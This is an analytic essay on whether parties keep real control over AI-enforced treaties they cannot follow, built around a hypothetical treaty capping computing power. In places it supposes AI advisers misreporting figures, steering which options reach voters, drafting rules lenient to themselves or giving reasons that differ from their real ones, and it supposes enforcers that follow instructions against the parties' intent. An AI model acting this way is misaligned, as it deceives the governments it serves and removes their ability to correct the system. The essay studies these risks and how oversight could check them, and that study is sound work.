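# Whether the right to revise machine-enforced agreements stays meaningful when people can no longer follow the terms

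## What a revision right is and what it takes to use one

Agreements between states, companies or members of an organisation usually include a revision right, which is the parties' power to change the terms by a set procedure. Until recently, human officials, inspectors and judges read the terms, decided whether a case fell under them, and imposed a penalty or let the matter go. Software now does part of this work in some private arrangements, and legal scholars have begun to plan for treaties in which AI systems would do it. Terms are machine-enforced when software or an AI system applies and enforces them without a human decision in each case.

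Parties to a machine-enforced agreement could keep the right to revise it but become unable to use that right, because the terms have grown too complex to follow, change from week to week, or depend on how an AI system interprets them. No AI-enforced treaty exists yet, so this is partly a forecast. But treaty law already has detailed rules on revision, and economists have long studied people who have the right to decide but lack the information to decide well.

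### How agreements change when people apply them

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, sets out the general rules for treaties. Under it, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. If a treaty has many parties, each must receive notice of a proposed amendment and may join the negotiation, and the amendment does not bind a party that stays outside it. States may write a different procedure into their own treaty. Some of the parties may also change the terms just among themselves, within limits, which lawyers call modification. A commentary chapter, *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties*, says the line between amendment and modification is clear in theory but difficult to handle in practice.

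Parties to a treaty can also agree on what the text means without changing it. Their agreement is an authoritative interpretation, and anyone who interprets the treaty must take account of it. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, worked out the details in conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). Under these conclusions, interpreters presume that parties who agree on a reading mean to interpret the treaty, not amend it. The agreement also requires a common understanding that the parties "are aware of and accept". Silence can sometimes count as acceptance, but governments can hardly have agreed on a reading that none of them has noticed.

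Expiry and withdrawal end obligations instead of changing them. A treaty can run for a fixed term, or all the parties can agree to end it at any time. One party can withdraw on its own if the treaty allows it. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may withdraw only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. A party may also withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state normally cannot withdraw from only part of a treaty.

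A fixed term ends the agreement if nobody acts, whereas an amendment clause leaves the existing terms in force unless an amendment passes.

Under the Convention, the grounds on which a state can challenge its own consent include error about a fact, fraud, corruption and coercion, but not failure to understand the terms. A plea of error fails if the circumstances put the state on notice of a possible mistake, so a government that signed an amendment it knew it could not understand would have trouble relying on error. Treaty law protects a state's right to decide but leaves the state responsible for understanding what it is deciding.

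### What machine enforcement alters

Human enforcers let some breaches go unpunished. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, attributes this to limited human attention and staffing, and expects that AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale could find and penalise even the most minor breaches. Gaps in enforcement can be useful because they let officials leave an outdated treaty term unenforced for a while. The Commission's conclusions also allow for the possibility that parties agree temporarily not to apply a treaty, without taking a position on its meaning. An enforcer, the system that applies the terms and imposes the consequences, keeps applying an outdated term until somebody changes it or switches enforcement off, so parties need formal revision in cases that officials could once handle through discretion.

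Kolt also warns that AI agents might produce rules too fast for people to know what the law is at a given moment, or justify them by reasoning that people cannot understand. Rules that adapt in real time, which already occur in online communities of AI agents, would lack the generality and publicity that legal theorists require of law. A person who wants to challenge a rule could incur the penalty before any court hears the challenge. Most of this is prediction about legal systems in general and agents more capable than people. It applies to treaties only to the extent that governments let such agents set the terms as well as enforce them.

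How much people lose also depends on the kind of term. Fixed code is a rule that programmers write into software, and it runs unchanged until someone replaces it. Blockchain organisations, whose members vote on programs that hold and pay out shared money, rely heavily on it. A lay member may be unable to read the code, but an expert's understanding of it stays accurate for as long as the code is in use.

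When an agreement has self-adjusting parameters, the parties consent to a method, and a system uses it to recalculate the values as new data arrives. Wages tied to a price index are a familiar low-tech example. The parties often cannot foresee the values the method will produce. Correcting a single value may achieve little, because the next recalculation can undo it. A lasting amendment has to change the method, which is usually harder to understand than the values.

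The remaining kind is ordinary text that an AI system interprets. The article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes this for states, with AI agents that follow their government's instructions except where an action would breach a designated treaty. Any official can read such a treaty, but its practical effect depends on how the system interprets it, and a new model may interpret the same text differently.

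### A hypothetical cap on computing power

Suppose two rival states agree to cap the computing power that either may use to train AI systems. A single number would not work, because chips differ and a fixed limit grows looser every year as better training methods get the same result from less computing. The treaty has an AI enforcer translate the cap into 40,000 thresholds, sorted by data centre, type of chip and kind of work, and update them weekly. The enforcer slows down any site that exceeds its threshold. Either state may propose an amendment, but both must approve it, and the process takes 90 days from proposal to effect.

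About 13 updates occur in those 90 days. If each update changes every threshold, the enforcer sets some 520,000 new values before any vote takes effect. The status quo in this treaty keeps changing, so a government that rejects an amendment is left with whatever values the enforcer calculated that week, and different ones the next.

The figure of 40,000 is invented, but *Treaty-Following AI* does suggest that states could write far more detailed treaties than they do now, because AI agents can process very long documents. Such treaties could include obligations specific to single military bases or data centres. The article concedes that governments may not want to negotiate texts this detailed. The computing-cap treaty avoids this problem because governments negotiate only the cap and the method.

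### Holding the right and being able to use it

Both governments in this example hold formal authority, the recognised right to decide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish this from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the relevant information. In one of their illustrations, shareholders have limited control over a board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. A revision right can likewise become nominal, meaning that it still exists on paper but no longer affects what happens.

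The following checklist for telling a usable right from a nominal one is this reference's own, and has no standing in treaty law:

1. The parties know what the terms now do.
2. They can tell a better amendment from a worse one.
3. The change takes effect before the harm is done.
4. The enforcer applies the new terms as the parties meant them.

Each can fail in the computing-cap treaty. Suppose one state's weather service runs its forecasts on the same chips that AI developers use for training. The enforcer detects the similarity and, over several weeks, lowers 900 thresholds slightly. The government finds out when the forecasts get worse. At one minute per threshold, reading a single weekly update takes about 667 hours, a week of full-time work for 17 people, and even they could miss the pattern because none of the 900 cuts looks odd on its own.

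Nobody needs to read every threshold, just as no finance minister reads every tax return. A good summary of what the terms do would be enough, which is why the checklist covers that and not what each term contains. But if the enforcer writes the summary, the government is relying on the enforcer's account of itself.

The governments may know that something is wrong without knowing how to repair it. They might have two drafts to choose from. One exempts a list of weather sites. Officials can understand it in five minutes, but it would let someone hide a forbidden training run at a listed site. The other rewrites the formula the enforcer uses to distinguish forecasting from training. This could close that loophole or open a larger one at several hundred other sites, and the officials can't determine which by reading the draft. Each side may also suspect that the other side's experts can tell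 which it would do.

Revision also takes time. By the time an amendment drafted against this week's thresholds takes effect, the thresholds will have been updated about 13 times. Some harms can wait that long, but if a threshold is too loose by mistake, a state could finish a dangerous training run in two months, and no later amendment would undo it. Leaving the treaty may take even longer, because treaties without a withdrawal clause require twelve months' notice by default, which allows 52 more updates. A faster amendment procedure would help, but it would give officials less time to compare drafts. An emergency pause would help the weather service immediately, but it would suspend the cap as well as the error.

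Finally, suppose the governments pass the exemption in time and raise the 900 thresholds. The enforcer still has to keep each state's total under the cap, so it makes room by lowering the thresholds for university laboratories. Or it interprets "weather forecasting" as public forecasts only, and keeps slowing down the private firm that warns ships of storms. In both cases the enforcer has followed its instructions without doing what the parties meant. To discover this, the governments have to know what the terms now do, which is the same knowledge they lacked before the revision.

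No legislature fully meets all of these conditions. Members of parliament vote on budgets they have not read, yet people still regard parliaments as having power over spending. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and for some terms but not others. Two governments might no longer be able to follow the thresholds but still understand the overall cap they set. Whether that would give them enough control depends on how much of the treaty's practical effect comes from the thresholds, which in this example is a great deal.

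An obvious remedy is to give the governments AI help of their own. In AI-advised revision, AI systems find, draft or assess amendments, and humans approve or reject them. The adviser is the system that recommends amendments or explains them to the parties, and it may also be the enforcer. An adviser could go through 40,000 thresholds every week and might well have caught the 900 cuts, but it would be one more system that officials cannot fully check. Whether it helps them therefore depends largely on congruence, a term from Aghion and Tirole that here means the probability that the option the adviser prefers is also good for the person advised. It also depends on agenda-setting, the choice of which options reach the people who vote. If a government sees only two drafts out of a possible two thousand, whoever picked those two has made most of the choice. The case for AI-advised revision relies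 heavily on the success of scalable oversight, in which AI researchers work on methods for people to supervise AI work that they could not check unaided.

### Good outcomes and human decisions

Whether outcomes stay good for people and whether people still decide them are separate questions that can have different answers, though people who argue about these matters often confuse them. Suppose the adviser in the computing-cap treaty is excellent. Over five years the governments approve all forty of its proposals, the cap holds, and the weather service gets its chips, but no official could explain why any of the proposals was better than the alternatives. The outcomes are good, but the adviser has in effect chosen them. Now suppose the governments replace the thresholds with ten numbers that a minister can explain on television. People are deciding again, but developers soon find ways around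 the numbers, and some computing escapes the cap.

Evidence on one question therefore does not settle the other. If an experiment finds that people choose better amendments with AI advice, the advice has improved outcomes, but the participants may have simply deferred to it every time. Officials who reject a third of the drafts an AI system gives them are still deciding, but they may be rejecting the wrong drafts.

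Some people value making the decision themselves, whatever the outcome. On their view, a treaty binds a state because the state agreed to it, and agreement is weak when nobody on the state's side understands the terms. Someone who cares only about outcomes can reject this view and still have reason to worry about a right that exists only in name, because a revision right is partly insurance. The parties need it most when the enforcer or the adviser has gone wrong. By then, a government that has spent years approving what it could not follow may have no staff left who could write an amendment without the adviser.

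## The view that revision rights become a formality

A government that can no longer write an amendment without its adviser still has its vote, its veto and its 90-day procedure. Some researchers expect people to end up in roughly this position towards law in general, even if every AI system does what its owners ask. They write mostly about national law and government, and none of them discusses treaty amendment clauses, so applying their arguments to treaties is an inference. Their arguments are also mostly reasoning about the future and rest on few observations.

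### How people could lose their say without anyone taking it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why present-day states serve their citizens tolerably well. Citizens steer the state deliberately, for example by voting, and the state cannot run without their taxes and their work as soldiers, clerks and judges. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may matter more than voting. They point to rentier states, which live on oil money or similar income instead of taxes and tend to respond less to their citizens' needs.

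The legal system also depends on people. They write the laws, and however rigid the wording, an official or a judge uses some discretion before a rule affects anyone. If AI systems draft, interpret and apply the law, that human discretion disappears, and the law no longer has to be simple enough for human officials to work with. In the milder version of what Kulveit and colleagues expect, "Democratic processes might persist formally but become less meaningful." Politicians still pass the laws, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and "what the law even is". In the more extreme version, the rules suit machines better than human readers, and citizens cannot navigate them without AI help.

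A right to revise is weakened most when the people who hold it have to ask an AI system what the law is. A minister who gets a draft from the system can still compare it with the existing rules if she knows what those rules do. If she has to ask the system about that too, she has nothing independent to compare the draft with.

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand over administrative work for ordinary reasons, without any AI system needing to seize power or even want it. AI administration is cheaper in the long run and can put new regulations into effect almost at once. Rulers may also like officials who never build up a following. Above all, states compete, and one that insists on human staff may fall behind those that don't. The result can gradually move away from what people want even though each system meets the goals its operators set.

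Two rival governments could easily negotiate the computing cap in this way. Both might want weekly updates, because a monthly schedule would give the other side more time to exploit an outdated threshold, and both might accept a longer, more technical formula because the simpler one had a loophole. Each step would look sensible to the people taking it, and neither government would ever decide to give up its power to revise the treaty. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar end state, in which people keep their votes while machines make the real decisions, but its only evidence is a simulation.

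The argument from dependence applies only partly to treaties. A treaty's enforcer relies on governments for electricity, data and access to the sites, and a government that controls these can cut them off. Citizens facing an automated state might not have this leverage. But it is crude, because using it stops the whole cap, as an emergency pause would, rather than just the faulty thresholds.

### Speed, reasoning and enforcement

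Kolt calls this danger legal disempowerment and thinks preventing it should be a central aim for researchers who want AI agents to follow the law. He warns that rules could change too fast for people to know them, and that reasoning could be too alien for people to follow. For example, AI judges might reason in a language that only other AI systems can read. AI legislators might set standards of care that no human could meet, such as a duty to watch for an unfathomable number of risks. In both cases, people would be subject to the rules but unable to propose better ones.

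He also fears that perfect enforcement, where every breach is punished, could end civil disobedience, which people have often used against bad laws. A treaty between states has no close equivalent of a protest march, but perfect enforcement could similarly keep states from gathering evidence for an amendment. Suppose a university wants to show that its threshold is needlessly low. The obvious way is to run above the threshold for a month and let inspectors confirm that nothing dangerous happened. If an enforcer slows the machines within seconds, the university can't run that test, and the case for changing the threshold stays theoretical.

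Kolt also points out a conflict of interest. An AI agent that helps write the rules for AI agents could make them lenient, for instance by drafting loose cryptocurrency regulations that leave it free to trade. A treaty would face this problem whenever its enforcer also acts as adviser, because some amendments would concern the enforcer's own powers.

Kolt also allows that AI agents might strengthen the rule of law by making law more consistent. Consistency would also help the parties to a treaty, since they could predict what an enforcer will do without following how it gets there. But they would need another way to predict how it would enforce an amendment, whose terms nobody has tried yet.

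### Why good decisions may not be enough

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) gives a reason to object to the amendments even if they turn out well. By algocracy he means government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. In an algocracy, humans may well stay in the process and sign every order.

Danaher separates two complaints about algorithmic systems that people tend to confuse. One is that the systems are hidden, because they collect data about people covertly. The other is that they are opaque, because people could not follow their workings even with full access. If the governments in the computing-cap treaty published all 40,000 thresholds every Monday, nothing would be hidden, but the treaty would be just as opaque.

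He argues that growing reliance on algorithmic systems threatens the legitimacy of public decision-making. A legitimate process must let people take part in it and understand it, and this reliance leaves less room for both. He models the argument on one by the political philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know most. If good results were all that made a government legitimate, people would have to hand power to whoever produced the best results, and an algorithm could qualify as easily as a committee of experts.

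Someone who cares only about results will reject the first step. Danaher answers that judging by results alone would permit courts to treat witnesses cruelly if this made verdicts more accurate. He does not want to judge by procedure alone either, because a respectful and open process can still lead to a terrible decision. He considers both, so a good record counts in a system's favour but is not decisive.

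He asks that people understand more than the system's general purpose, but not every detail. Taxpayers must be able to examine and criticise the factors an algorithm uses to pick out likely tax evaders, not just know that it does so, because the state is going to coerce them based on its output. By this standard, the governments in the computing-cap treaty would need to know which features of a workload make the enforcer treat it as AI training, rather than only that the enforcer "detects training".

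He illustrates the problem with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each new item wherever there is free shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers know the company does this to waste less space and speed up orders, but they cannot find anything without directions from the system. The officials looking for 900 small cuts among 40,000 thresholds are in much the same position, except that warehouse workers find out immediately when the directions are wrong.

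Danaher thinks making such systems understandable is possible in principle but very hard. Companies and agencies keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that its own programmers may be unable to explain, and each new algorithm is built on many older ones. He also doubts that giving every citizen a personal AI assistant would solve the problem. Mixed teams of humans and computers played the best chess of the time, but strong human players could be a handicap on these teams because they second-guessed the machine too often. If that pattern holds elsewhere, people with assistants would get better results by learning to defer to them. Unlike most of the systems Danaher had in mind, AI systems can now explain themselves in fluent prose, but an official still has to find out whether the explanation matches the calculation.

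*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a direct reply to Danaher, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public, and that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant sense. This is a fair correction to the general argument, but it applies less well to a treaty with an amendment clause, because the parties have a specific right under the text and opacity stops them from using it. The governments that signed the treaty also remain answerable to their own citizens for what it does, whether or not an algorithm has duties of its own.

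Danaher also does not conclude that people should simply refuse opaque systems. Tax agencies are short of staff, algorithms can search financial records continuously, and a well-built system might be less biased than the officials it replaces. A state that rejected such systems to keep its procedures understandable would lose revenue and might treat people less fairly.

### Why a government would approve what it cannot follow

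In a simple model by Aghion and Tirole, a government that knows it cannot follow the drafts keeps approving them, and is right to do so. The model has a principal, who has formal authority, and an agent, who looks for projects and recommends one. Here the principal is the government and the agent is its AI adviser.

Several amendments are possible. They all look alike at first, and at least one is bad enough that picking at random would be a mistake. The government studies the options and learns them fully with probability E, while the adviser learns them with probability e. If the government knows the options, it chooses its own favourite and gets a benefit of B. If only the adviser knows them, the adviser recommends its own favourite, which is worth αB to the government on average, where α is congruence. If neither knows them, nothing passes and the benefit is zero.

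Before subtracting the cost of studying, the government can therefore expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB,

and the adviser decides the outcome in a share (1 − E)e of all cases.

A government that has failed to understand the options can approve the recommendation, reject it, or choose another amendment blindly. Choosing blindly risks a terrible outcome, and rejecting brings nothing. Approving brings αB on average, which is more than nothing as long as congruence is above zero. So the government approves because it has no better option, not because it is lazy or its trust is misplaced.

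This example compares a government that understands most amendments with one that has come to depend on a very capable adviser. The figures are invented to show how the model works.

| | Government knows the options (E) | Adviser knows the options (e) | Adviser decides | Benefit if congruence is 0.9 | Benefit if congruence is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed government | 0.6 | 0.7 | 28% | 0.852B | 0.74B |
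| Dependent government | 0.05 | 0.95 | about 90% | 0.862B | 0.501B |

With congruence at 0.9, the dependent government does slightly better than the well-informed one, although it makes only 5% of the decisions itself. An auditor who looked only at results would therefore have no reason to complain. The dependent government gets a little less from many of its amendments, but it faces a problem for which nobody has a proposal in only about 5% of cases, against 12% for the well-informed government. It also avoids most of the work of studying drafts.

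Control can disappear without any visible loss until congruence falls. When it falls to 0.5, the well-informed government loses about 13% of its benefit and the dependent one about 42%. Congruence might fall because the supplier replaces the model behind the adviser, or because voters elect a government with different aims while the adviser keeps serving the old ones.

The model also explains why a sensible government would let its expertise run down. Ignoring the cost, the marginal value of E is (1 − αe)B, because the government's own knowledge helps only when the adviser would have missed the best option or recommended a different one. With the figures above and congruence at 0.9, that value drops from 0.37B to 0.145B as the adviser improves. A finance ministry looking for savings would notice that the treaty specialists rarely change an outcome.

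If congruence then falls to 0.5, the value of the government's own knowledge rises to 0.525B, more than three times its earlier value. In the model, the government would respond by studying more, because it knows how congruent its adviser is and can adjust its effort to match. Real governments have to guess at congruence from results they may not understand, and they need years to train specialists. The pessimistic conclusion depends on these two added assumptions, which are plausible but go beyond what Aghion and Tirole show.

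Their account of why superiors lose control fits the computing-cap treaty closely. Superiors lose control when they have too many matters to study any of them properly, or when they must decide quickly. Company directors who first look at the annual report when it arrives for approval, for example, usually have to accept it. Control also weakens when several superiors share the benefits of checking, or when all of them must agree before they can intervene. The treaty has thousands of thresholds, weekly updates and two governments that must both approve any change. With twenty members the problem would be worse, because a government that commissioned a thorough study of a draft would pay the whole cost and get only its own share of the benefit.

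Blind approval stops being rational, however, if a bad amendment can do serious harm. The simplest version of the model assumes that an amendment that suits only the adviser is worth zero to the government. If it instead does harm H, approving is worthwhile only if αB is greater than (1 − α)H. At a congruence of 0.9, the government should approve until the possible harm exceeds nine times the benefit, and at 0.5, only until the harm exceeds the benefit. A loophole that allowed a dangerous training run might well do more than nine times as much harm as an ordinary improvement does good, so a government could reasonably refuse any amendment of that kind that it did not understand.

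Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar case in a footnote, with a more hopeful result. If the agent can provide evidence that the principal can verify, the principal can withhold approval until the agent has ruled out the harmful option. A veto is then useful even to a government that could never have found the best amendment itself, because the government can make the adviser prove that a proposal is safe. This only works if officials can check the proof, and the kind of opacity Danaher describes would prevent that. Refusing also has a downside in the computing-cap treaty that it doesn't have in the model, because the thresholds keep changing. If they are getting worse, even a doubtful amendment may look better than none.

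### People already live under law they do not understand

Most people could not explain the tax code that applies to them and rely on accountants, lawyers and officials who can, yet elected governments can still change it. If people can have real authority over rules they don't understand, the formality view may be treating a familiar condition as a new danger. Kolt mentions a related objection, that the law has had to deal for centuries with corporations and governments, which are also far more capable than any individual. He describes its record as mixed.

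The comparison with tax law has a weak point. Few people understand the whole tax code, but somebody understands any given clause, and a member of parliament who opposes the clause can hire that person. The holders of a revision right need someone who understands the terms and works for them, even if many citizens and some ministers don't understand the terms. The formality view describes a situation in which no such person exists any longer, which is not yet true of ordinary tax law.

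Defenders of the view can add that human experts are many, slow and answerable. Each of these holds up to a point.

Because there are many experts, they can catch one another's mistakes. If two lawyers each have a 20% chance of missing a loophole, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. Two AI advisers that run on the same underlying model may miss the same things, and then a second opinion adds almost nothing. Kolt warns of such a "legal monoculture", since a handful of companies make the leading models and any bias in one of them would reappear in every agent built on it. The difference is one of degree, because lawyers attend the same schools and copy one another's contracts, so their mistakes can also overlap. Governments could narrow the difference by insisting on advisers from separate developers when they buy them.

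Human experts change rules slowly, which gives everyone else time to read a new rule before it applies. Thresholds that change weekly leave much less time. Fixed code avoids this problem, but AI-interpreted text partly brings it back, since the model can change overnight. But the parties choose the pace when they write the agreement. They could have the enforcer update its thresholds once a year and accept a cap that is out of date for most of that time.

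Human experts also know they can be held to account, since a parliament can question an official and a client can sue a lawyer. Kolt doubts that penalties would work the same way on AI agents. Developers may not want to build in sanctions that cost them business, very capable agents might be hard to switch off, and nobody knows whether the threat of penalties would deter them. But a treaty could make the supplier liable for damage, and replacing a model is easier than replacing a civil service. Either remedy requires someone to notice the fault and trace it to the adviser. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a review of AI decisions would depend on more AI, in which case the governments would again be accepting a system's answer without checking it themselves.

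Danaher accepts that people already defer to experts, but he regards this as a compromise that they should get rid of if they can, and he expects it to become less acceptable as the gap in understanding grows. Someone content with today's arrangements need not share that value judgement, and the point about discretion in Kulveit and colleagues does not depend on it. People can tolerate not understanding the law partly because other people apply it and often notice when a rule produces an absurd result. A human inspector who found that the cap was slowing down storm forecasts would probably have asked someone before acting. An AI enforcer might learn to do the same, and if it did so reliably, the parties could safely leave much more of the treaty unread.

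## The view that AI advice keeps humans in control

Defenders of AI-advised revision accept that officials will never read 40,000 thresholds, but don't think they need to. They argue that a government has to know what it wants from a treaty and whether it is getting it. An AI adviser that shares the government's aims can then find the terms causing a problem and draft changes to them. People already rely on doctors this way. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can describe the pain in her knee, hear what each treatment would probably do, and decide whether to have an operation.

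The arguments for this view come mostly from outside treaty law. They draw on research into how voters use advice, on American administrative law, and on speculation about AI systems that negotiate for rival states. Some AI advice of this kind already exists in national politics. The French government built an AI model to help its parliament consider amendments, according to *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025).

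### From complaint to vote

Suppose storm forecasts in one of the two states in the computing-cap treaty have been arriving two hours late since the spring. The minister writes to the adviser in ordinary language that the forecasts are late, ships are at risk, and nobody meant the cap to affect weather services. She doesn't need to know about thresholds to write this.

The adviser compares every weekly update since the spring and finds the 900 lowered thresholds. All of them apply to sites where thousands of chips work on one job for hours and constantly exchange data. AI developers train models this way, and weather services compute forecasts the same way. The adviser concludes that one part of the enforcer's method caused the changes. Officials can't confirm this by reading the method, but they can ask for a demonstration. The adviser changes that part in a copy of the enforcer, and the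 900 thresholds go back up.

It then drafts several options and forecasts what each would do. The figures here are invented.

| Option | Delay in storm forecasts | Forbidden computing a cheat could hide | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present terms | 2 hours | no change | ships stay at risk |
| Exempt a list of weather sites | none | up to 3% of the cap | private forecasters get no relief |
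| Rewrite the formula that detects training | none | between 0.2% and 6% of the cap | thresholds change at several hundred other sites |
| Give weather sites a fixed allowance, with inspections | 20 minutes | up to 0.5% of the cap | inspectors visit each site twice a year |

The ministers can now argue about a question they understand: how much delay they would accept in return for a smaller loophole. A state with a long coastline might want the exemption, while its rival worries more about cheating. If they agree on the allowance, the adviser drafts the legal text and the change to the enforcer's method, and both governments vote.

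The forecasts are also useful after the vote. If storm warnings are still an hour late three months later, either the adviser was wrong or the enforcer is not applying the amendment as the parties intended. The adviser can also list the thresholds that fell to accommodate the allowance, so the university laboratories don't have to discover their losses themselves.

This procedure would help with most of the conditions for a usable revision right. It does little about speed, since the amendment still takes 90 days, although quick drafting leaves the governments more of that time to compare options. But every figure in the table comes from the adviser. If the adviser reported that the exemption could hide 3% of the cap when it could hide 30%, the ministers would make a careful decision on false information. The adviser also set the agenda by choosing the options.

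### Choosing well without knowing the details

In their 1998 book *The Democratic Dilemma*, the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins studied when people can safely rely on someone who knows more. Lupia (2004) sets out the theory and its tests in *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma*. He calls a voter competent if she would make the same choice with more information. By this definition, the minister who votes for the allowance is competent if she would still vote for it after studying the enforcer's whole method.

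Voters can sometimes meet this standard with very little knowledge. When California voted on five competing insurance measures, Lupia's exit poll found that badly informed voters who knew about the endorsements voted much like well-informed ones. Legislators also depend on such shortcuts. They face hundreds or thousands of bills, and they leave much of the fact-finding to committees, which delegate it to civil servants and experts.

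The theory uses a simple model in which a speaker tells a listener whether a proposal is better or worse than the alternative. The listener estimates how likely the speaker is to know the answer (k) and to share her interests (c). A knowledgeable speaker tells the truth if he shares her interests and lies if his interests conflict with hers. If nothing outside the conversation keeps the speaker honest, believing him makes sense only if k is above zero and c is above one half.

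A vote on an amendment fits this model well, because the government either accepts the draft or keeps the status quo. Suppose the adviser knows whether the amendment is good, while the government thinks it equally likely to be good or bad. The earlier limit on blind approval then applies, with c in place of congruence. At c = 0.6, for instance, the government should follow a recommendation to accept only if the harm from a bad amendment is at most 1.5 times the benefit from a good one.

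Outside forces can make up for doubtful interests. One is verification, which the model treats as a probability v that the listener receives the truth whatever the speaker said. The message is then true with probability

v + (1 − v)c.

If c is only 0.5 but verification works 80% of the time, the message is true 90% of the time, so the government can rely on the adviser as much as on an unchecked one with c at 0.9. The alternatives to verification are penalties for lying and costly effort, which the speaker must make to speak at all and which the listener can see.

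Lupia and McCubbins tested the model by having people predict coin tosses for a dollar per correct answer. An adviser told them "heads" or "tails", and hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser knew the result and whether he gained when they guessed right or when they guessed wrong. Some trials added verification, a penalty or a cost of speaking. Lupia concludes that people in a range of such settings can choose competently without knowing the details. However, the subjects knew the rules of the game and the experimenters could always tell who had lied, and neither would be true when governments take advice on a treaty.

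Of these conditions, knowledge is probably the easiest for an AI adviser to meet, at least for the treaty's technical effects, because the adviser can read every update and run the method on test data. It may be less able to predict how the rival state will respond or how much delay in a storm warning the public would tolerate.

Common interests are harder to establish. The supplier may have customers who would profit from a loose cap, or training may have given the model aims that nobody intended. Governments could also easily misjudge whether an adviser shares their interests. In a telephone survey of 1,464 people, Lupia and McCubbins told most of them that one of two well-known talk show hosts supported or opposed spending on prisons. How far the host swayed them depended on whether they thought he knew the subject and generally agreed with them. An adviser that writes fluently and uses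 the minister's own vocabulary could seem both knowledgeable and like-minded. Lupia adds that a listener who doesn't already know enough can make a competent choice only if these impressions are correct.

Officials can verify some of the adviser's claims. They can use a copy of the enforcer to check that the 900 thresholds rise, but they can't check before the vote how much computing a determined cheat would hide over the next two years. Penalizing the supplier for lies depends on catching them. If officials catch one lie in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times what the supplier gains from a lie to deter lying.

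The condition that AI undermines most is that the sender must put in substantial effort. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) describes this effect on American agencies, which must publish proposed rules and invite comments. A detailed comment used to take expertise and perhaps a lawyer's time, so it indicated that the sender had something at stake and something worth saying. With AI, producing one takes almost no effort or money. Even before generative AI, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on one 2017 decision were fake, according to New York's attorney general. Similarly, a 300-page analysis from an AI adviser is no evidence of sincerity. The adviser's supplier could provide some evidence by putting up a large sum that it would forfeit if the forecasts turned out badly wrong.

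### Checking the reasons for an amendment

Judges regularly review decisions by agencies that know far more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, thinks people could supervise AI systems in a similar way. A judge who can't tell whether a safety limit is right can still check whether the agency explained its decision, considered all the evidence before it, and gave its true reasons instead of inventing better ones afterwards. Even if officials in the computing-cap treaty couldn't assess the formula, they could likewise refuse an amendment because the adviser ignored an objection from the university laboratories.

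Caputo also wants AI systems to take public comments into account, partly because the people affected often know things that experts don't. He suggests that humans might keep directing the most serious matters themselves, such as critical risk thresholds or the military use of autonomous AI. He thinks it could be reasonable to delegate the technical thresholds that determine when a company must run a full safety evaluation. People would have to give the system clear guidance, and an accountable person might still have to approve the result. A similar division in the computing-cap treaty would leave the cap to ministers and most of the 40,000 thresholds to the enforcer.

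He calls the analysis preliminary, and part of it applies poorly to treaties. American agencies must give reasons for their rules, and courts can enforce that duty by striking rules down. Two rival states would have to create a court with that power and agree to obey it.

In a later essay, *AGI's Bureaucratic Future*, Caputo argued that AI could improve government agencies more generally and make them easier to scrutinise. Broughel, an economist, replied that this assumes the reasons an agency gives are the ones it acted on. He thinks the public processes are largely formalities and that officials mostly shape their decisions elsewhere. If officials' incentives stay the same, AI may only help them write better justifications. But the formalities have some effect. He cites a government survey of 52 agency offices, almost all of which said that public comments had led to at least some substantive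 changes in their rules.

In a note published with the reply, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to examine agency decisions. Schmitz and Bryson similarly argue that bureaucracies can always adopt AI in ways that make them more legitimate and rational, but that this takes careful design of both the system and the institution.

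Broughel's objection applies to AI-advised revision because a government might choose an amendment for private reasons and have the adviser write respectable reasons for it. The computing-cap treaty offers some protection, because the other government has an interest in finding loopholes and may have its own adviser to look for them. That protection fails if leaders on both sides would quietly prefer a weaker cap.

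The adviser's explanation may also differ from what produced its recommendation. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to examine a model's internal workings, or monitor the text it writes while reasoning, and so learn more about its reasons than anyone can about a human official's. Officials can also run the adviser again with different facts, which they can't do with a minister. If its stated reason for preferring the allowance is that ships are at risk, they can remove the ships from the data and see whether the recommendation changes. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

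### Settlements that people do not follow in detail

A more speculative argument doesn't rely on people inspecting the details at all. Rival states often arm themselves even when both would be better off with an agreement, because a state that disarms can't be sure the other will keep its promises. Powerful AI systems might solve this by acting as an enforcer that reliably follows agreed rules. The systems would have to be able to construct the settlement, and people would have to trust them, but people would not have to understand how the settlement works.

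Proponents expect trust to be a fairly small obstacle. By then, leaders would already depend on AI systems to run much of the economy and the armed forces. The same systems would negotiate the settlement, explain to leaders why it was better than the alternative, and possibly enforce it. Leaders would not need to trust the systems completely, since the alternative might be a war, or a rival with overwhelming weapons within months.

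Rival systems could also inspect each other's weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour, or jointly train a new model to enforce the agreement. But inspecting the weights does not by itself show how a model will behave, and one side might subtly sabotage the joint model. The reply is that states need only enough verification to make the deal worth accepting, as with treaties now.

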